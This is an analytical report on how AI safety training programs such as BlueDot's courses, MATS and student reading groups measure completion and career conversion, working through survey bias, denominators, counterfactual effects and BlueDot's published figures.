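# How many people move from AI safety courses and fellowships into paid AI safety work: the published conversion and drop-off figures

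## What a conversion rate measures

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Employers include AI companies with safety teams, nonprofit research groups, government institutes and university labs. Much of the training for these jobs happens outside degree programs, in free courses, reading groups, bootcamps and fellowships. The organizations that run these programs publish figures on how many participants later work in the field. Funders use them to decide what to pay for, and applicants use them to judge whether a program is worth their time.

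The usual route into AI safety has four stages. The first is an introductory course, a part-time class or reading group that teaches the field's main ideas over several weeks and requires no research. BlueDot Impact runs some of the best-known ones. The second is either a bootcamp, such as ARENA, which teaches machine-learning engineering, or a part-time research project, such as those SPAR arranges between newcomers and mentors. The third is a research fellowship, such as MATS, in which participants spend several months, usually full-time, on a research project under a mentor. The fourth is a paid job in the field.

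Many people take some other path. An experienced machine-learning researcher may go straight to a job, while others do two fellowships in a row, or apply for a job first and take a course after being rejected. Multiplying the rates of separate programs therefore does not give the odds of getting from a first course to a job, because the people at each stage did not all come from the stage before. And if someone does a course, a project and a fellowship on the way to one job, three organizations may each count that job as a success.

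### One cohort, four percentages

To define most of the terms, suppose 1,000 people apply to a program. The program admits 400 of them, and 240 finish. A year later, the staff send a survey to the 240 finishers. 100 people answer, and 60 of the 100 have a job in AI safety.

A conversion rate is the share of people at one stage who reach a later stage within a stated time. Drop-off is the share who do not reach the next stage. Here, 160 of the 400 people who got in did not finish, so the drop-off was 40%. The response rate is the share of people sent a survey who answered it, here 100 of 240, or 42%. The denominator is the group a percentage is calculated from, and the same 60 people give very different percentages depending on which group is used.

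| Denominator | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who applied | 60 / 1,000 | 6% |
| Everyone the program admitted | 60 / 400 | 15% |
| Everyone who finished | 60 / 240 | 25% |
| Everyone who answered the survey | 60 / 100 | 60% |

All four divisions are correct, and a program could report any of them as its conversion rate, but they rest on different assumptions about the people nobody heard from. Reporting 25% assumes that none of the 140 finishers who didn't reply had a safety job. Reporting 15% also assumes this of the 160 people who left early, some of whom may have left because they found work. Reporting 6% adds the same assumption about the 600 rejected applicants. The 60% figure requires no assumption about anyone outside the 100 who replied, so it describes only them.

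Programs more often report a placement rate, which is the share of their alumni reported to be in AI safety work, whether or not the program is the reason. "Alumni" can mean the 400, the 240 or the 100, so a placement rate given without its denominator could correspond to any of the three lower rows of the table.

### Four choices behind a figure

Some published results count the people who found jobs but don't give the number of participants, so readers can't calculate a conversion rate. Kairos, which runs SPAR and a program for university group organizers called Pathfinder, identified around 80 people who took full-time roles at core AI safety organizations after its programs. The rate would be 40% if the programs had 200 participants and 2% if they had 4,000.

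A conversion rate also depends on what counts as AI safety work. A salaried researcher at a safety nonprofit clearly counts. It is less clear whether to include an independent researcher living on a six-month grant, a doctoral student with a safety-related thesis, or a security engineer at an AI company whose work protects model weights but whose job title doesn't mention safety. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, which covers scholars who stayed for a further research phase after the main fellowship, reports that 61% were in full-time AI safety work within five months, but only 6% were at technical safety organizations, while 33% were doing independent research. The 61% therefore overstates how many had a job with an employer.

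The conversion rate also depends on when graduates are surveyed. Paschal (2014), in *Accuracy in Student Placement Data*, looked at how engineering schools count graduates with jobs, and noted that surveys six months after graduation typically report higher placement than surveys before students leave campus. Fewer graduates answer the later surveys, though, so waiting gives a more mature but less complete picture of outcomes. A long wait also allows more time for other influences. If an alumna of a reading group joins a safety lab three years later, after a master's degree and a fellowship, it is hard to tell how much the reading group contributed.

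Finally, some participants already work in the field when they start. Suppose 12 of the 60 people counted as converts in the invented cohort had safety jobs when they applied. Only 48 people then moved into the field. The other 12 could not have converted, so they should also be removed from the denominator, which makes the rate 48 of 228 finishers, or 21%, instead of the 25% in the table. BlueDot's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* accounts for this by comparing the 18 people who were in the field at the start with the 123 counted there later. Without this adjustment, a program's conversion rate includes jobs that participants already had, and it rises as the program admits more people who already work in the field.

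### Surveys and profile searches

Organizations learn what became of their alumni in two ways. They ask them, or they look them up.

A survey can collect information that outsiders can't see, such as what a job involves day to day or whether the person was already planning the move before the program. Its typical error is that people with good news are more likely to reply. This is a form of selection bias, which arises when the people who are admitted, or who answer, differ from the rest in ways that affect the outcome. MATS staff describe their own 2025 alumni survey as "heavily skewed toward engaged/successful alumni".

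Paschal simulated how large the error can get. In a made-up class where 75% of the students heading for industry had a job, the apparent rate rose to about 85% when students without a job were half as likely to answer. If none of them answered, the apparent rate was 100%, even though 84% of the whole class had responded. Assuming that people without a safety job are half as likely to answer has a larger effect on the invented AI safety cohort, because more of its members are in that position. About 103 of the 240 finishers would then be in the field, or 43%, compared with the survey's 60%.

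But a low response rate does not prove that a result is biased. About half of UK-resident graduates answer Britain's national graduate survey. HESA's *Reflecting on Graduate Outcomes survey response rates in unpredictable times* (2020) reports that the 2017/18 results were unbiased for the sector as a whole, though less reliable for small groups, such as one subject at one university. AI safety cohorts, with a few dozen or a few hundred members, are closer in size to those small groups.

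In a profile search, staff or outside researchers look for each alumnus on LinkedIn, personal websites and employers' staff pages. This avoids the main weakness of a survey, which is that people may not reply, but some alumni have little information online. In *Where do our students go?*, Herbrechter, Mattern and colleagues (2026) searched for 333 graduates of a German medical school and reliably identified 176 (52.9%). Women were 59.5% of the graduates but 48.3% of those found, probably because more women than men change their names on marriage. The researchers also warn that directors and chief physicians may be easier to find than other doctors, which would exaggerate how many graduates reach senior posts.

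If researchers count the people they can't find as outside the field, the conversion rate comes out too low. Dropping those people from the denominator tends to make it too high, since having a job is often what makes a person findable. Bryant (2021), in *Using State Workforce Data to Report Graduate Outcomes*, describes an overestimate of this kind at Western Washington University. Staff there had supplemented a graduate survey with LinkedIn searches, but added only graduates for whom they found an employment record, so everyone they added counted as employed. This method covered 42.7% of the class of 2014–15 and gave an employment rate of 82.7%. State wage records covered 93.4% of the class and gave a rate of 75.2%. The comparison is a little rough, because Bryant had to adjust the wage-record rate upward for federal and self-employed workers, whom the records leave out.

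Profiles also need interpreting. For *Applying inter-rater reliability to improve consistency in classifying PhD career outcomes*, Stayart, Brandt and colleagues (2020) had six coders, all university career-development staff, classify the same 572 alumni records, and measured how often they chose the same category. The coders disagreed often enough that the team rewrote its definitions and tried again with eight coders and 219 new records. Agreement improved, but the coders still read some faculty posts differently. A "program director", for example, may do different work at a university and at a consulting firm. Job titles in AI safety pose the same problem. A "research engineer" at a large AI company may work on safety or on making AI more capable. If one person searches profiles without a written definition, readers can't tell how often a second person would have classified them differently.

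Surveys and career lookups have different weaknesses, which is a good reason to use both. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* uses survey answers from participants in the camp, a part-time research program, and adds career lookups for 101 participants to counter response bias.

### How far off a survey can be

Without knowing anything about the people who stayed silent, one can still work out the range in which the true share must lie. Call the response rate r and the share of respondents in AI safety work p. Call the share among non-respondents s. The true share for the whole group is then

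true share = rp + (1 − r)s

The program knows r and p. It does not know s, but s cannot be less than 0 (none of the silent alumni are in the field) or more than 1 (all of them are). Putting in those two extremes gives the bounds:

rp ≤ true share ≤ rp + (1 − r)

*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applies this reasoning, which Manski first set out in 1989, to election polls. The width of the interval is 1 − r, the share of people who did not answer. Surveying more people narrows it only if a larger proportion of them reply. One of the paper's examples is a 2024 New York Times/Siena poll with 1,532 respondents and a stated margin of sampling error of 2.8 points. The callers had tried more than 113,000 voters, so the bounds for the same poll are almost 99 points apart.

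For the 240 finishers in the invented cohort, r is 100/240, or 0.417, and p is 0.60. The lower bound is 0.25, and the upper bound is 0.25 + 0.583, or about 0.83. Between 60 and 200 of the finishers are therefore in AI safety work, and the survey alone cannot narrow that range. If the program must print a single number, Dominitz and Manski recommend the midpoint of the interval, here 54%, because it minimizes the largest possible error. The midpoint could be off by at most 29 points, whereas the survey's 60% could be 35 points too high.

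A program can narrow this wide interval in two ways. One is to make an explicit assumption. If alumni who didn't respond are no more likely than respondents to be in the field, which seems reasonable given how graduate surveys tend to err, then s is at most p and the true share lies between rp and p, or 25% to 60%, with the headline figure at the top of the range.

The better method is to search for the finishers who didn't answer the survey. If staff look for all 140 and find 100 of them, 20 in safety jobs and 80 elsewhere, only 40 remain unknown. Between 80 and 120 of the 240 finishers are then in the field, or 33% to 50%, which rules out the survey's 60%. These bounds account only for missing people, not for errors caused by a loose definition of safety work or a profile that is two years out of date.

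### Placement, counterfactual effect and acceleration

Even a complete and accurate placement rate doesn't show what effect the program had. The counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened to participants and what would have happened to them without the program. Acceleration means bringing someone into AI safety work sooner than they would have arrived anyway. Three hypothetical alumni of one program all now work at safety organizations, so all three count as placements, but the program affected them differently. Ruth had a signed job offer from a safety lab before the program began and took part over the summer while waiting to start, so the program had no effect on whether she entered the field. Tomasz was a civil engineer who joined out of curiosity, with no thought of changing careers. He would still be designing bridges if he hadn't joined, so his whole career in AI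 safety is a counterfactual effect. Leila had already decided to leave her software job and would have found a safety role after two years of studying alone. The program helped her find one in six months, an acceleration of eighteen months.

All three add the same amount to the placement rate. The date of the count also affects how Leila's case looks. One year after the program began, her case resembles Tomasz's, because she is in the field and would not have been without the program. After three years it resembles Ruth's, because Leila would have been in the field either way. Asking alumni what they would have done without the program gives some evidence, but they can only guess. Comparing participants with similar people who did not take part would give firmer evidence. The obvious comparison group is rejected applicants who scored just below a program's admission cutoff, but no program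 has yet published such a comparison.

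## Who finishes an introductory course: BlueDot's attendance and project records

Many people who start an introductory course do not finish it. The most detailed public figures come from two rounds of BlueDot's AI Alignment course, which began in March and June 2024. BlueDot has since replaced that course with shorter ones and does not appear to have published comparable figures for them.

Adam Jones, who worked on the course at BlueDot, wrote retrospectives of both rounds. According to BlueDot Impact's *AI alignment March 2024 retro*, the introduction to the March set, the team wrote them mainly for itself, but also for other readers, including possible funders. They openly describe faults, including software that wrongly removed people from the course.

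### How the course ran

The course was online. After an icebreaker meeting, participants spent each week on one topic. They did the readings and exercises alone, then joined a discussion group of up to eight or nine people, led by a facilitator. In the March course, this learning phase had seven sessions. In the project phase that followed, each participant worked on a small individual project, and the groups met four more times (sessions 8 to 11). BlueDot added an eighth learning session to the June course, so its projects began a week later.

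Before the first meeting, BlueDot had accepted the participants' applications, and the participants had confirmed their places by sending in the times when they could meet. The percentages below therefore cover people who had already shown some commitment.

### From the first meeting to a finished project

Jones's *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (2024) reports that 93% of confirmed participants in the March round reached the icebreaker. Jones's *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (2024) reports that 74% of participants attended session 7, the last of the learning phase; 54% attended session 8, the first project meeting; and 39% attended the last project meeting. Thirty-six percent submitted a project, and Jones expected late entries to add one to three percentage points.

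Attendance fell by 19 points between the icebreaker and the end of the learning phase, and by another 20 points in the week when projects began. BlueDot had reshuffled the discussion groups at that point so that people with similar projects could meet together. This put participants with strangers, often at a new time, and one facilitator wrote that the new groups "had a much higher attrition rate". Jones later considered the reshuffle a mistake. The drop in attendance overstates how many people gave up, because some participants preferred one-to-one calls with their facilitator and others skipped meetings to work on their projects.

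In the June 2024 course, BlueDot kept participants in the same groups throughout. BlueDot Impact's *June 2024 alignment course updates* also describes plans for write-up templates, and examples of good projects from March, which participants had often asked for. Jones's *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (2024) reports the results and compares them with the two previous rounds.

| Share of participants | Early 2023 | March 2024 | June 2024 |
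|---|---|---|---|
| Attended the last learning session | 44% (estimate) | 71% or 74% | 67% |
| Submitted a project | 17% | 36% | 50% |
| Submitted a high-quality project | not given | 15% | 28% |

The June retrospective gives attendance at March's session 8 as 71%, but the earlier retrospective gives it as 54% and lists that session as the first project meeting. The 71% is probably a recount of the last learning session, which is the proper comparison for June's session 8.

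The bottom row follows from the submission rate and the share of submissions that judges rated high-quality, which was 42% in March and 56% in June:

March: 0.36 × 0.42 = 0.15

June: 0.50 × 0.56 = 0.28

If only the submission rate had changed, the June result would have been 21% (0.50 × 0.42). Better marks and extra submissions therefore contributed about equally to the increase from 15% to 28%.

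The increase in submissions is stronger evidence of improvement than the higher marks, which depend on the judges. BlueDot had previously found judges through staff, facilitators and personal contacts. In June it advertised for them and screened applicants with a short work test, so some of the improvement in marks could come from more generous marking. Clear communication was also one of the criteria, and a write-up template could raise that mark without improving the research.

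Jones was unsure what had raised the submission rate. The possible causes were the stable groups, a template for project proposals, explicit weekly goals, peer feedback and the sample projects. BlueDot introduced all of these at about the same time, for a new set of participants, so the data can't separate their effects. The improvement came after the last learning session. For every 100 people at that session, March participants submitted about 50 projects and June participants submitted 75. Attendance at the session was slightly lower in June, which Jones attributed to the extra week.

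The 17% from 2023 is a poor baseline because that round was BlueDot's first attempt at projects, and many of them were closer to career planning than to research. The round ran from February to April, though Jones dates it sometimes to February and sometimes to March. BlueDot Impact's *Who we are* calls its project phase "totally unstructured and not helpful", and adds that the organization was not tracking attendance at the start of 2023, which is why the 44% is only an estimate. The rise from 17% to 36% partly reflects a change in what participants were supposed to produce.

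Jones also compares the March round with online courses in general, where 2% to 15% of people typically complete an eight-week course. That comparison makes BlueDot's completion rate look better than it should, because anyone can enrol in most large online courses, while BlueDot's participants had applied, been accepted and confirmed their places. BlueDot's own Pandemics course of October 2023 is a better benchmark. In that course, 62% attended the last learning session, 35% attended the last project session and 25% submitted a project. The alignment course had higher rates on all three measures, though it covered a different subject and had different participants.

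### Who left early

*Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) compares drop-out rates in the March round by how participants had heard of the course. The average rate was 17%. It was 7% among people who came from a search engine, 9% among those from the YouTube channel Rational Animations, and 33% among those from LinkedIn advertisements.

It's hard to conclude much about advertising from these figures because, as Jones warns, BlueDot accepted very few people from the advertisements. If there were nine, the drop-out rate would be 33% with three drop-outs and 22% with two. None of this group submitted a high-quality project, but at the course's average rate of 15%, nine people would submit none about a quarter of the time by chance. They were also about as likely as everyone else to miss no more than one session (33% against 30%).

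The 17% drop-out figure also seems low given that 61% of participants missed the last project meeting. It evidently leaves out many people who stopped coming without formally leaving. The figure depends partly on how BlueDot kept its records. BlueDot used software to remove anyone who missed two sessions in a row, but it removed some people by mistake, and Jones suspected that it had also failed to remove others.

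Career stage made a clearer difference to attendance.

| Career stage | Average sessions attended | Same, without people who never came | Average absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 7.6 | 8.5 | 1.8 |
| Undergraduates | 5.9 | 7.6 | 3.2 |
| High schoolers | 4.5 | not given | 3.4 |

The two columns of averages make it possible to work out how many people never came. For professionals, 7.6 divided by 8.5 is 0.89, so about 11% attended nothing. For undergraduates the same sum gives about 22%. No-shows therefore explain roughly half of the gap between the two groups, which shrinks from 1.7 sessions to 0.9 once they are out of the calculation. (Both shares are higher than the 7% of confirmed participants who missed the icebreaker, so these averages probably cover a wider group, such as everyone BlueDot accepted.)

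Jones suggests that professionals have steadier schedules and more practice at turning up, and that those who take an online course may be more serious than the average undergraduate. The high schoolers, a small group, had the worst attendance, even though BlueDot had set a very high bar for admitting them and had tried to pick committed ones.

Good attendance and good projects did not always go together. By career stage, PhD students had the highest rate of high-quality projects, at 27%, while postdocs and professors had the lowest, at 6%. Jones guesses that PhD students did well because the project resembles work they already do and their hours are flexible. The rate was also high, at 30%, among people who came from LessWrong, a web forum where many users write up small pieces of research.

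After seeing these figures, Jones planned to prioritize PhD students and give less priority to undergraduates. This would raise a course's attendance and project rates even if the teaching stayed the same. If two programs, or two rounds of one program, admit different people, differences in their rates may therefore reflect who was admitted.

### What the application ratings predicted

BlueDot's staff rated every application on a five-step scale from "strong no" to "strong yes". They usually accepted people rated "weak yes" or "strong yes", plus some rated "neutral". Jones then checked whether accepted applicants rated "strong yes" did better on the course than the other accepted applicants.

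| Outcome in March 2024 | "Strong yes" | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Missed at most one session | 28% | 30% |
| Submitted a high-quality project | 14% | 12% |
| Recommended by their facilitator | 11% | 5% |

The differences in attendance and projects are small enough to be due to chance. The difference in recommendations was statistically significant (p = 0.04). If the ratings had no connection with recommendations, a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time. This is modest evidence, particularly because Jones tested three outcomes. If the ratings predicted none of them and the outcomes were independent, at least one test would still be significant at the 5% level about 14% of the time.

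User interviews suggested to Jones that the best applicants were keener to learn but also busier, and that these two tendencies might be cancelling out. Several held senior posts, and some saw no need for a course project because their jobs already involved similar work. Facilitators could notice someone impressive in a discussion even if that person missed sessions and submitted nothing.

The test covers only people BlueDot accepted. Ratings could be useless for ranking them and still be good at screening out people who would have left in the first week. Jones looked up a few rejected applicants and found some who seemed to be seriously trying to enter AI safety or had already succeeded. Jones concluded that BlueDot probably should have accepted them.

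Jones also saw some predictive power in the application ratings because people rated "neutral" made up 25% of the course but only 20% of its "strong participants". That argument is partly circular, because Jones counted someone as a strong participant if they had submitted a high-quality project, been recommended by a facilitator, or received a "strong yes" on their application. Automatically including everyone with the top rating lowers the share of neutrals in the strong group, whether or not the ratings predict anything.

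Jones calls these measures "highly lossy proxies for impact", meaning they miss a lot of what BlueDot cares about. One participant, who worked in national security, did a promising project at work but could not share it, so BlueDot could not fully evaluate it. Others fell ill or had a family emergency. A couple skipped the project to concentrate on AI safety work they were already doing, and completion rates do not distinguish them from people who lost interest.

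BlueDot used the proxies because it wanted to know whether graduates go on to do useful work, which takes years to see and is hard to attribute to a course. Its published count of graduates' careers covers the 2022 class, which took the course before BlueDot tracked attendance. The two records therefore can't show whether people who finish the course are more likely to end up in the field than people who leave halfway.

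### BlueDot's courses since 2024

BlueDot's main introductory course is now *AGI Strategy*, which takes 25 hours over five days or five weeks. The course page gives totals of more than 10,000 alumni and 12,000 people trained, but it is unclear whether "trained" means that people finished. The page gives no completion rate, and completion rates for BlueDot's other 2025 and 2026 courses don't appear to be public either.

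New figures would be hard to compare with the old ones because the course format has changed. A five-day course gives people less time to drop out than a three-month one. The project is now a separate 30-hour course, the Technical AI Safety Project Sprint, which BlueDot Impact recommends taking after its Technical AI Safety course. People who sign up for it have already chosen to do a project, so a higher share of them should submit one.

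The requirements for a certificate have varied too. In March 2024 a participant could earn one by attending almost all the learning sessions, or by attending most of them and submitting a project of at least moderate quality. BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Fast-Track*, a short course, required attendance at all five discussions.

### Reading groups run by students and volunteers

Student societies and volunteers run similar courses, often with BlueDot's materials. Few of them publish completion figures, and those that do define completion differently.

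| Program | Admitted | Finished or still attending | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge online course, summer 2021 | 168 | about 120 | 71% |
| Harvard and MIT, autumn 2022 | about 130 | about 60 | 46% |
| Germany, winter 2023 | up to 118 | 30 | 25% or slightly more |
| Germany, summer 2024 | 82 | 38 | 46% |

The Cambridge course, the forerunner of BlueDot's, was run by EA Cambridge, a local effective altruism group, with discussion groups of about five. The 71% figure is the share of participants who attended at least three-quarters of the discussions, a stricter standard than attending the last one. Many participants had spare time because much of the world was under lockdown.

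The Harvard and MIT figure comes from HAIST and MAIA's *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, which the organizers wrote before the groups had finished, so the final share may have been lower. Attrition was much worse at MIT. The possible reasons the organizers give include a later start, no office to meet in and fewer friends joining together. They also noted that participants' favorite topic, recent work on how neural networks function internally, came in weeks 7 and 8, after many had left.

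AIS Collab Germany accepted 82 applicants in summer 2024. Of these, 60 came to at least one session and 38 completed the course, which is 46% of those accepted and 63% of those who came at least once. AI Safety Collab, which coordinates such courses for local groups, advertised a "63% completion rate" when it invited organizers to join its 2025 round. The match suggests that its figure excludes the 22 people who never attended. No-shows were even more common in winter 2023, when 55 of the 118 applicants never attended.

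AIS Collab Germany lists 236 of the 312 people accepted in spring 2025 as active, and presents this as an improvement from 73% to 76%. But "active" had previously meant attending at least one session, and in 2025 it meant being assigned to a group. The 2025 completion figure is still blank. The report also gives the share of participants planning to pursue AI safety as about 25%, based on end-of-course questionnaires. Only about 8 of the 60 active participants replied in summer 2024, so 25% would be two people.

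Drop-out can also distort a before-and-after survey. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, Lucy and Josh describe asking participants at the University of British Columbia how far they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average was 3.41 among 22 people after the first session and 3.69 among 16 people after the last. The average would rise if the least interested people left, even if nobody changed their mind. The answers were anonymous, so the organizers could not compare each person's answers across the two surveys.

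The volunteer groups fell furthest behind BlueDot on projects. The German course received fewer than five projects in winter 2023 and two in summer 2024. In British Columbia, a few participants expressed interest in an optional project over a holiday, but none did one. When the organizers tried again with a one-day event in the week before final exams, two people came. BlueDot scheduled four weeks of project meetings, and Jones found that participants valued the meetings mostly for holding them to their goals.

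Georgia Tech's student group has published no completion rate, but it has estimated how many people stay involved afterwards. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Yixiong and Parv describe 16 introductory groups of six to eight students in the 2024–25 academic year, or 96 to 128 people. They estimate that more than 90% of the society's organizers and engaged members had taken the course, but fewer than 20% of students who take it become engaged members.

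## From course to career: BlueDot's 2022 class two years later

BlueDot has published one detailed count of how many people from an introductory course went on to work in AI safety. It covers the 2022 round of the AI alignment course, which Dewi Erwan and Jamie Bernardi ran using a curriculum by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Erwan, a co-founder of BlueDot, posted the results on BlueDot Impact's *Blog* in May 2024 as *2022 AI Alignment Course*. The share of the class working on AI safety had risen from 5% to 37%.

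### How BlueDot made the count

BlueDot Impact received 450 applications and offered places to 342 people (76%). The application form asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, and for applicants' AI safety experience and career plans. Staff estimated from the answers that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety when they were accepted.

Two years later, BlueDot staff searched LinkedIn, personal websites, blogs and other sources for signs that each member of the 2022 class was doing work motivated by AI safety. They also surveyed the alumni in January 2024. They concluded that 123 people were working roughly full-time on AI safety.

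One strength of this method is that it combines a survey with a profile search. Another is that staff had a record from January 2022 of what people were doing and planning then, which is more reliable than asking alumni to remember.

But Erwan doesn't give the survey's response rate or the number of people staff couldn't find. The 123 also aren't broken down by employer or type of work, so it is unclear how many had salaried jobs. The starting figure comes from application forms, and the later one from profiles and a survey. If staff used a looser definition of safety work in 2024, that accounts for part of the increase.

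### The figures recomputed

| Group | People | Share of 342 offers |
|---|---|---|
| Already working on AI safety when accepted | 18 | 5% |
| Working on AI safety in early 2024 | 123 | 36% |
| Net gain | 105 | 31% |
| Of the 105: no stated interest in a safety career | 20 | 6% |
| Of the 105: tentative plans for a safety career | 85 | 25% |

The first correction is small. Dividing 123 by 342 gives 36%, and 37% would require at least 125 people in the field. Staff may have made a slip or used a slightly smaller class for that one calculation.

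The net gain of 105 matters more, because 18 people were already in the field before the course began. Erwan treats the 105 as people who entered afterwards, which is correct only if all 18 were still in the field in 2024. If three of them had left, the 123 would include 108 newcomers. Excluding the original 18 from the denominator as well gives a conversion rate of 105 out of 324, or 32%.

All these percentages include everyone who was offered a place as a participant. Erwan uses 342 as the number of both participants and alumni. BlueDot couldn't exclude no-shows and drop-outs because it had no reliable attendance records for 2022. Facilitators could report attendance on a form after each session, but they mostly ignored it.

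Dividing by the number of offers is cautious in one way, because no-shows who never entered the field lower the rate. But someone who accepted a place, skipped every session and later joined a safety lab would still count as a success. If attendance at the last session was 67%, as Jones found for the learning phase in June 2024, about 113 people missed it, and anywhere from none to all of them could be among the 123 people in the field.

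### Redirected and accelerated

Erwan divided the 105 newcomers according to the plans in their applications. Twenty had expressed no interest in an AI safety career and either intended to do something else or had not done any career planning. Staff compared those plans with what the 20 had done since, read their survey answers, and judged that most of them would not be in AI safety without the course. The end of the post applies that judgment to all 20.

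The other 85 had wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans to get there, but were not yet contributing. Based on their survey responses, Erwan credits the course with helping them find good roles sooner and do better work in them. The number of the 85 who answered the survey is not public.

For short, the 20 are the redirected group and the 85 are the accelerated group. Calling someone redirected assumes that a person with no stated safety plans in January 2022 would not have entered the field by 2024 without the course. That is fairly plausible for someone with firm plans to become a doctor, but less so for a student who hadn't thought about careers yet, because that student would choose a career eventually and had just applied to a course on AI alignment. Erwan doesn't say how many of the 20 were in each position.

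Calling someone "accelerated" assumes that they would have entered the field without the course, but later. Many people never carry out their tentative plans, so some of the 85 might never have entered the field without the course. Others might have started the same job in the same month anyway. The split can therefore undercount or overcount the people whose careers the course changed.

Erwan also gives no estimate of how much time the course saved, and nobody else has published one. Suppose the 20 redirected people each work in AI safety for five years, which adds 100 years of work. Bringing the 85 forward by an average of three months would add about 21 years, and bringing them forward by a year would add 85. The 85 could therefore account for a small part of the benefit or nearly half of it.

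The same uncertainty affects the cost. BlueDot estimated that the course cost roughly £440 per student, or about £150,000 for 342 people. That is about £1,400 for each additional person in the field, or £7,500 for each person in the redirected group. Neither figure includes the cost of any later fellowship or degree that helped them get a job.

### Bernardi's objection

Two months before Erwan's post, the course's other organizer, Bernardi, writing as Jamie B (2024), argued in *How Educational Courses Help Build Fields* that alumni careers can't show what a course achieved. People take a course because its subject already interests them, Bernardi reasoned, so organizers can never know which of their students' later steps were due to the course. Bernardi recalled that most participants had read a book or a few blog posts about AI safety before they applied.

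Of the 123 people from BlueDot's 2022 class who were working in AI safety in early 2024, 103 (84%) had either already been working in it or had told BlueDot that they wanted to.

Bernardi still thought that courses are useful because they bring people into a field sooner, and that what alumni do next is the best statistic available. Before the course existed, newcomers were usually told to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website for research discussion, and to talk to researchers. Even very able people lost a lot of time working out what to read and in what order. A course could save them that time, which supports the view that courses speed up people already heading into the field more than they change people's career plans.

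By 2022, though, someone BlueDot turned down had better options than that. The curriculum was a list of readings on a web page, so they could read it alone or with a local group that ran a course from it. By early 2024, BlueDot Impact estimated that more than 100 groups were using its curricula. Compared with these options, a place in BlueDot's own class probably saved a 2022 participant less time. The follow-up also leaves out anyone who entered the field after using the curriculum elsewhere, so it may understate the curriculum's effect and overstate the effect of the class.

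Erwan's split by prior plans addresses part of the objection. The objection mostly holds for the 85, since they were already interested and the claim is only that they moved faster. It is weaker for the 20, who wrote down their plans before the course, so hindsight can't have changed those plans.

But a person can be interested in a subject without planning a career in it, and all 342 people were interested enough to apply. Other things could also have influenced them over two years. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the attention that followed may have led some of the 20 to reconsider their careers even if they hadn't taken a course.

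It would help to know how many of the 342 had no safety plans when they applied, which BlueDot recorded on its application forms but hasn't published. If there were 40, half of them entered the field, compared with 30% of the 284 others who were not already in it. That would be surprising and would suggest that the course changed minds. If there were 200, only 10% of them entered, compared with 69% of the other 124, and it would be easier to believe that a few would have done so anyway. BlueDot also hasn't published what happened to the 108 applicants without offers.

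Bernardi suggested giving courses narrower aims so that organizers could measure them more concretely, for instance by counting participants who complete a project that builds towards a safety career. This is quicker than waiting two years, but the problem remains because the most motivated people are also more likely to complete projects.

The 6% in the redirected group comes closest, of the percentages in the follow-up, to an estimate of how many people are in the field because of the course. It is based on BlueDot's own assessment of 20 people, and it is slightly too high by Erwan's first wording.

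### The 25% claim

In November 2026, BlueDot Impact's homepage gave a different figure, stating that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of completing a course. The site doesn't define an impactful role, state how many graduates the percentage is based on, or explain how staff learned what graduates went on to do. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, a 2026 audit of 17 programs, reports the same three omissions.

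The result could change a great deal depending on what counts as an impactful role. BlueDot teaches biosecurity as well as AI safety, so the role may have nothing to do with AI. It might also be unpaid or part-time. BlueDot offers Career Transition Grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people leaving their jobs to enter the field, and it is unclear whether receiving one counts as landing a role, which would mean BlueDot is funding some of its own placements.

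"Graduates" is also unclear, and could mean everyone who enrolled, earned a certificate, or answered a survey. BlueDot encourages people to take AGI Strategy first and then a specialized course, so someone who completes both may be counted twice. "Land" suggests a new role, but BlueDot doesn't say whether it excludes people who already held their roles.

BlueDot's older statements don't settle these questions.

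| When | BlueDot's count | Statement about jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2024 | over 2,000 graduates | none |
| 2025 | about 5,000 trained | about 1,000 in "high-impact jobs" |
| March 2026 | over 6,000 alumni | 25% within six months |
| 2026 | over 7,000 trained | "hundreds" at Anthropic, DeepMind and UK AISI |
| November 2026 | over 10,000 alumni | 25% within six months |

The 2025 row comes from a BlueDot Impact job advertisement and works out at 20%. This figure can't be compared directly with the 25%, because it counts people who held a high-impact job at the time, regardless of how long they took to find it or whether they had it before the course. The mention of three large employers comes from a profile of BlueDot Impact on a jobs site. "Hundreds" out of 7,000 could be 3% or 10%.

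The counts of people trained are inconsistent too. BlueDot Impact's *About us* lists 400 participants in 2022, 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. The total of 4,800 matches the job advertisement. But 2022 and 2023 add up to only 1,300, and BlueDot already claimed over 2,000 graduates of its AI safety courses on a page setting out its plans for 2024. The 400 for 2022 is also higher than the 342 in Erwan's follow-up, possibly because of rounding or because it includes people outside that class. At least some of these totals must use different definitions or cover different periods.

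Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact* preserves a copy of the homepage from March 2026, with the same 25% claim. BlueDot added about 4,000 alumni between March and November without changing the percentage. 25% of all alumni would have been 1,500 people in March and 2,500 in November. But anyone who finished a course after May had less than six months to find a role by November, so the 25% can't be a completed measurement of all 10,000 alumni. It may describe an earlier group of graduates, but BlueDot doesn't say which.

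A total of 2,500 would also be about as large as the whole field. In an October 2026 podcast from BlueDot Impact, Erwan estimated that two to three thousand people work full-time on making AI go well. That group includes some BlueDot alumni, but also many people who never took a BlueDot course. Either "impactful roles" covers much more than full-time AI safety work, or the 25% applies to far fewer than 10,000 people. For example, if only alumni who finished their course count, and two-thirds did, the total falls to about 1,700. In either case, the claim can't be used as a placement rate in AI safety for BlueDot's alumni.

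### Why later classes may do worse, or better

The 2022 class makes up about 3% of the alumni BlueDot now counts. More than half of those alumni took a course in 2025 or 2026, and there are several reasons to expect a smaller share of this later group to enter the field.

One is recruitment. At the start of 2023, BlueDot Impact relied entirely on word of mouth. People who hear about a course that way are more likely to already know someone in AI safety, who can also help them find a job. BlueDot has since advertised to people with no such connection. It probably now reaches more people whose careers it could redirect, but fewer who were already heading into AI safety work.

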